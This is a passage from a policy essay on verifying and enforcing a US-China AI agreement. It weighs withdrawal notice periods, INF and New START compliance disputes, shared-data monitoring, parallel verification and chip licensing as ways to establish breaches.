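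Scher and colleagues also list stronger barriers to leaving that depend less on the departing state's cooperation. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently disable the chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or members could put important data centres in third countries. Each method would immediately harm a state that left, but it would also give a foreign government the power to shut down computers that hospitals, banks and ministries use. Washington and Beijing would probably resist that more than a long notice period.

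Finke recommends a much shorter notice period of four months for a different kind of departure. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading members and begins building data centres, and the members need to be able to leave before it overtakes them. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less.

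Finke assumes that members can't prevent an outsider from obtaining chips or predict when it will. If they could, they might have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. He also argues that an agreement that leaves members too little freedom makes violations more likely, because a government that can't lawfully withdraw within a reasonable time may decide to cheat.

Finke's proposal protects a member against an outsider, while MIRI's protects everyone else when a member leaves. One agreement could do both by letting a member leave in four months if an independent body confirmed that an outsider was catching up, and requiring 12 months' notice in any other case.

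Whichever notice period applies, a state should not be able to escape a case about its past conduct by withdrawing, as Canada did. The UN Security Council affirmed in 2009 that a state remains responsible for breaches of the NPT that it committed before withdrawing. The European Court of Human Rights kept its authority over Russia's conduct up to September 2022, and in July 2025 it held Russia responsible for shooting down flight MH17. An AI agreement should preserve inspectors' access to records and machines until any open case ends, even if the notice period runs out first.

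### What can happen in a year

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. If that pace continued, a 12-month notice period would span three doublings:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

If an AI system could complete a 16-hour task at the start of the notice period, its successor could complete a 128-hour task by the end, which is more than three weeks of full-time human work. Over Finke's four months, the task length would only double, to 32 hours.

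These figures describe largely unrestricted development, so progress would be slower if every member respected the training limits during the notice period. They are more relevant to a nonmember, or to a departing state that started racing on the day it gave notice. A member that waited the full 12 months while a competitor kept up this pace could fall very far behind. Finke puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, so a year of one-sided restraint would more than erase it.

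### How the rival's response changes the choice

Much of what a major AI power would gain from an agreement is its rival's restraint, and whether it loses that by leaving depends on what the rival does next. Suppose that 40 of the 50 units of benefit in the model come from the rival's restraint, and the other 10 from things such as access to the chip trade. As in the second situation, the power loses 40 units by complying and 75 by defying, and the exit penalty is 10.

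| What the accused expects of its rival | Cost of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| It will respect the limits whatever happens | 10 + 10 = 20 | Leave |
| It will race only if the accused leaves | 50 + 10 = 60 | Comply |
| It will race whatever happens | 10 + 10 = 20 | Leave |

The prospect of a race deters the accused power from leaving only if it believes that its own decision will determine whether the race happens. If it expects its rival to respect the limits regardless, it can leave and still benefit from the rival's restraint, and if it expects the rival to race anyway, it would gain nothing by staying and would fall behind.

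A higher exit penalty could help in the first case, because with a penalty above 30 the great power would lose less by complying than by leaving. The rival might impose it by cutting off trade, or by attacking data centres under Article XII, though an attack on a nuclear power could start a war. In the last case even a high penalty might fail, because the great power could lose far more than 40 by complying while the rival raced.

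The two powers therefore need to convince each other that they would respond to an exit and that they would not leave first. Notice periods affect both beliefs. A long notice period gives the rival time to prepare a response, which makes leaving less attractive. But under an ordinary withdrawal clause, the rival has to give notice too. If China gave notice a month after the United States, it would remain bound for a month after the American limits ended, so it might be tempted to give notice first. Drafters could remove the advantage of going first by allowing every other member to leave on the same day as the first.

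Preparing for an agreement to end can also undermine it before anyone has left. Finke warns that companies that expected an agreement to expire on a fixed date would spend the months beforehand preparing for faster development. Companies would have the same incentive during a notice period. If Chinese firms began hiring engineers and reserving electricity after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, the US government could take this as proof that China had always planned to race, and would then be less likely to cancel its withdrawal.

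## Ways to establish a breach without a formal verdict

The United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons for decades without an international body that could find either in noncompliance. Each government judged for itself whether the other was complying. The United States and China could do the same with AI. They could also let a secretariat publish facts without ruling on them, or build the limits into the chips, so that a breach has consequences before any vote.

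### The missile dispute that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It allowed similar missiles on ships and aircraft, and either side could test those on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests. A government that suspected cheating could call a meeting of the treaty's Special Verification Commission, where the parties could argue about the evidence but nobody could rule on it.

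Russia began testing a new cruise missile in 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials did not object at first because the missile might have been meant for ships or aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a 2018 briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains how they changed their minds. Russia had flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could look lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

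The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014, without naming the missile or giving its evidence. Russia denied the charge and complained about the lack of detail. US intelligence believed that Russia was asking for more information partly to learn how the Americans had found out. The commission met in November 2016 but made no progress. Russia did not admit that the missile existed until the United States published its Russian name, 9M729, in late 2017. Russia then said the missile could not fly 500 kilometres.

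At the commission's next meeting, in December 2017, the United States reportedly gave the serial number of the disputed missile and the date and place of its launch. Russia replied that the treaty's exception for fixed test launchers covered the tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). The dispute therefore depended largely on whether the missile tested from the fixed launcher was the one Russia later put on trucks.

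Russia made three accusations of its own. It said that the target missiles in American missile-defence tests had forbidden ranges, that armed drones counted as cruise missiles, and that the Mk 41 launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that the targets were not weapons and that the Romanian launchers visibly differed from those that fire cruise missiles.

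An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) proposed that Russia show the missile to American experts. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display it and demonstrate its range if the United States proved that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused, arguing that an inspection could not establish how far the missile could fly, and demanded that Russia destroy it. Russia then displayed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign officers, but no American or NATO officials came.

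President Trump had already announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing the Russian violation and China's absence from it. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a Mk 41 launcher. The Pentagon said the system differed from the one in Romania, but the test made Russia's complaint look less far-fetched.

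### What an independent finding could have changed

Neutral experts could have measured the missile's fuel tanks, compared the results with American flight data, and examined the launchers in Romania. Investigating both complaints at once could have spared each government from having to concede first. An early finding would have been most useful, because Russia did not start deploying the missile until December 2016, more than two years after the public accusation.

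It would also have helped other countries. In December 2018 Russia asked the UN General Assembly to support the treaty and call on both sides to comply. The United Nations' *General Assembly Rejects Resolution Calling for Strengthening Russian-United States Compliance* recorded a vote of 46 to 43 against the resolution, with 78 abstentions. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that EU members and Japan voted against it and that China and Iran voted for it. Many of the abstainers probably wanted to avoid offending either side, but they also had no neutral account of who had broken the treaty.

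I doubt that an independent finding would have saved the treaty, because US intelligence thought Russia wanted to be free of its limits, and Trump objected that China had never accepted them.

It would have changed even less in the dispute over New START, the treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons. When the United States found Russia in noncompliance in January 2023, the main facts were not in doubt, because Russia had openly stopped inspections the previous August. Russia blamed Western travel restrictions, which it said kept its inspectors from working in the United States. Three weeks after the finding, President Putin suspended Russia's participation and, as Wasil and colleagues recount, gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. The United States cancelled Russian inspectors' visas in June.

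The United States and Russia both said they would keep to New START's warhead limits, but neither could properly check the other. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It would have expired then even without the US finding of noncompliance, because it allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had used in 2021. Neutral inspectors might have helped more than a neutral verdict, because Russia could not have objected that they represented a government that was arming Ukraine.

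### Publishing the facts and leaving the judgement to governments

The test-ban treaty's monitoring organisation sends its members both raw recordings and its own analysis. Its staff can flag events that look natural, but the treaty leaves member governments to make the final judgement about what happened. There is therefore no vote or verdict for a great power to block or overturn.

This works well when the evidence is strong. The network recorded all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the Security Council agreed on new sanctions within eight days of the last one. North Korea had itself announced that test, which made the decision easier. The signals behind the 2026 accusation against China were weak, so governments could interpret the same data differently, and no one had the authority to settle the matter.

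The system also depends on governments to keep sending data. In August 2019 an accident at a missile test site in northern Russia released radiation. Within days, four Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles stopped transmitting. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary, which was true because the treaty was not in force. An AI agreement could make an unexplained gap in the data a breach in itself, but someone would then have to rule on whether a government's explanation was acceptable.

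Training logs from data centres are much more sensitive than recordings of earthquakes, so the United States and China might share them only with each other. Scher and colleagues point to START I, under which each side gave the other almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment and formatting information needed to read it. A similar exchange of training logs would give the two countries much better evidence, but every other government would depend on what those two chose to reveal.

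### How parallel verification works in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft treaty, the United States and China would check each other while a joint technical body also collected evidence. Each country would use its own satellites and other intelligence, and would promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide activities from it. Both would interview researchers who used to work on forbidden topics. People who report violations could claim asylum abroad.

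Suppose American intelligence concludes from this evidence that China is running a forbidden project. If requests for an explanation and an inspection do not settle the matter, the United States would normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council before turning to the draft's "protective actions".

In an emergency, the United States can skip the milder steps, but it also decides what counts as an emergency. It must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the project has ceased, when China gives up the chips, or when the United States decides that the threat is over. Either power can block the council's later review, so the government that acts also makes the accusation, judges it and enforces the judgment.

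A simple calculation illustrates the danger. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that China is cheating. American intelligence would raise an alarm in 90 per cent of cases where China was cheating, and by mistake in 10 per cent of cases where it was not. The chance that an alarm is correct is then:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 per cent

If a second, equally reliable investigator independently reached the same conclusion, the chance would rise to 81 per cent. It would rise much less if the second investigator relied on the same satellite photographs as the first. China's own investigators could not provide this second opinion because Washington would not believe them, but an international inspectorate might be able to.

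The draft forbids reprisals against a protective action that meets its requirements, but the accused state would decide for itself whether the action had met them. If China decided that an attack on its data centres had not, it could retaliate in the belief that the agreement allowed it to.

Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks is necessary for its security. They argue that spelling out the conditions makes the deterrent clearer and helps prevent abuse. Requiring a public statement is better than allowing an unexplained attack. But written permission could make an attack easier to justify at home, and a mistake between two nuclear powers would be far more dangerous than an unfair vote.

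### Chips that stop without a renewed licence

Automatic limits would impose consequences without requiring any state to attack another. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips with built-in limits on computation and a system of offline licences. Each chip would need a digitally signed licence, valid for a set period or number of operations. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received a new one. The chip could check the signature itself, so it would not need an internet connection.

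If each chip's licence allowed 5 × 10^20 operations, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform half the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP before renewal. This would take about six days at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. The licence alone could not prevent a forbidden run, because the owner could renew it and continue, or combine the allowances of 2,000 chips. A simple counter also could not distinguish training a model from answering customers' questions, so someone would still have to check what the chips had been doing before each renewal.

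The system would therefore depend on who signs the licences. If both Washington and Beijing had to sign, either might be tempted to stop the other's chips by refusing to sign, even without evidence of a breach, just as either could withhold approval for a monitored run under the MIRI draft.

Letting each side halt the other's large training runs on demand would create the same temptation. If each side could order 20 three-day halts a year, it could stop a rival's project for 60 days without finding a violation. Requiring the accuser to halt its own largest run for the same period would discourage frivolous use, though a country that was behind might gladly accept the exchange.

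The MIRI draft has a more modest automatic rule. If the technical body decides that it cannot adequately verify how some chips are being used, their owner must switch them off. No one has to accuse the owner of cheating, but either power could still veto the technical body's decisions.

None of this is ready to constrain a determined government. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their mechanisms are not ready for use, especially those that require hardware changes. Scher and colleagues expect current technology to have security flaws that chip owners could exploit, so they would begin with inspectors on site or with the chips switched off. Owners of existing chips could also refuse to install new firmware.

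Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are hopeful that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. But they caution that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Shih and colleagues also call for more testing in their more recent paper. I found no public demonstration that two rival governments could reliably stop each other's training runs.

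Nvidia has also resisted, writing in August 2025 that its chips did not have kill switches and should not have them, because hackers or hostile governments could exploit such switches.

Automatic limits move much of the political argument to the design stage. The two powers would have to agree on how to count operations, who may inspect the chip designs, who holds the signing keys, and what happens to hospitals if the system fails. One advantage of arguing at that stage is that neither country yet knows which of them a strict rule would hurt.

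The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is an encouraging precedent. In the 1980s the United States repeatedly reported that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Many seismologists thought the American estimates were too high, because shock waves travelled differently through the rock at the Soviet test site than in Nevada. In 1988 scientists from both countries measured an explosion at each other's test site. The two governments then agreed on methods of verification, and the treaty entered into force in 1990, 16 years after they signed it. An AI agreement would have to take effect sooner, but joint tests beforehand could prevent similar false accusations.

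### Comparing the alternatives with a formal finding

The ratings below are my own judgements. They assume that the formal finding comes from an independent panel or a board without vetoes.

| Arrangement | Great powers would accept it? | Speed | Resistance to false accusation | Use to third states | Effect on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National determination | Yes, they already use it | Quick or slow, depending on the evidence | Weak | Low | The accuser may leave |
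| Shared data without a verdict | Probably, if it protects secrets | Days for a clear event | Good for strong evidence only | High for states with experts | Probably small |
| Parallel verification with protective actions | Doubtful | Hours or days | Weak | Low | Fear of attack may deter it |
| Automatic chip limits | Unlikely for now | Almost immediate | Depends on design and signing keys | Moderate | Leaving could disable the chips |
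| Formal finding | Only with difficulty | Weeks to years | Strongest, if inspectors have access | High | No clear general effect |

Sharing data looks like the best starting point because it requires less of the great powers than a finding does, and nobody can suppress it with a vote. It also fits what the two governments seem likely to build. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects their dialogue to produce several linked channels, including one between technical experts, rather than a single arms-control treaty. It also notes that Beijing has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, so even a simple data exchange would need new institutions.

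The fastest arrangements have the weakest protection against mistakes. A temporary halt to a training run is easy to reverse if the suspicion is wrong, so weak evidence could justify it. A long trade ban or a military strike should require much stronger evidence. Drafters could make a temporary halt automatic to allow time for an investigation, as long as it ended after a few days unless inspectors found evidence of a breach.

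### Why smaller states still need a finding

Letting each government judge for itself mainly suits governments that can gather their own evidence. During the INF dispute, the Dutch government told parliament in November 2018 that its own intelligence confirmed the Russian violation. Few countries of that size could have done this, and most had to choose between American claims and Russian denials.

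Smaller states would face the same choice over AI, and their decisions could affect the outcome. Washington might ask Malaysia to stop renting computing power to a Chinese company, or Beijing might ask Brazil to cut off an American one. A finding would let either government say it was acting on the decision of a body it belonged to, instead of having to rely on the accuser's word or hire experts to interpret technical data.

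An accused power might also want a body that can clear it. Russia charged that US launchers in Romania violated the INF Treaty. The United States insisted that they complied, but no neutral authority could confirm this, so Russia could repeat the charge until the treaty ended. If the same panel could either find China in breach or dismiss a false charge against it, China would have at least one reason to let the inspectors in.
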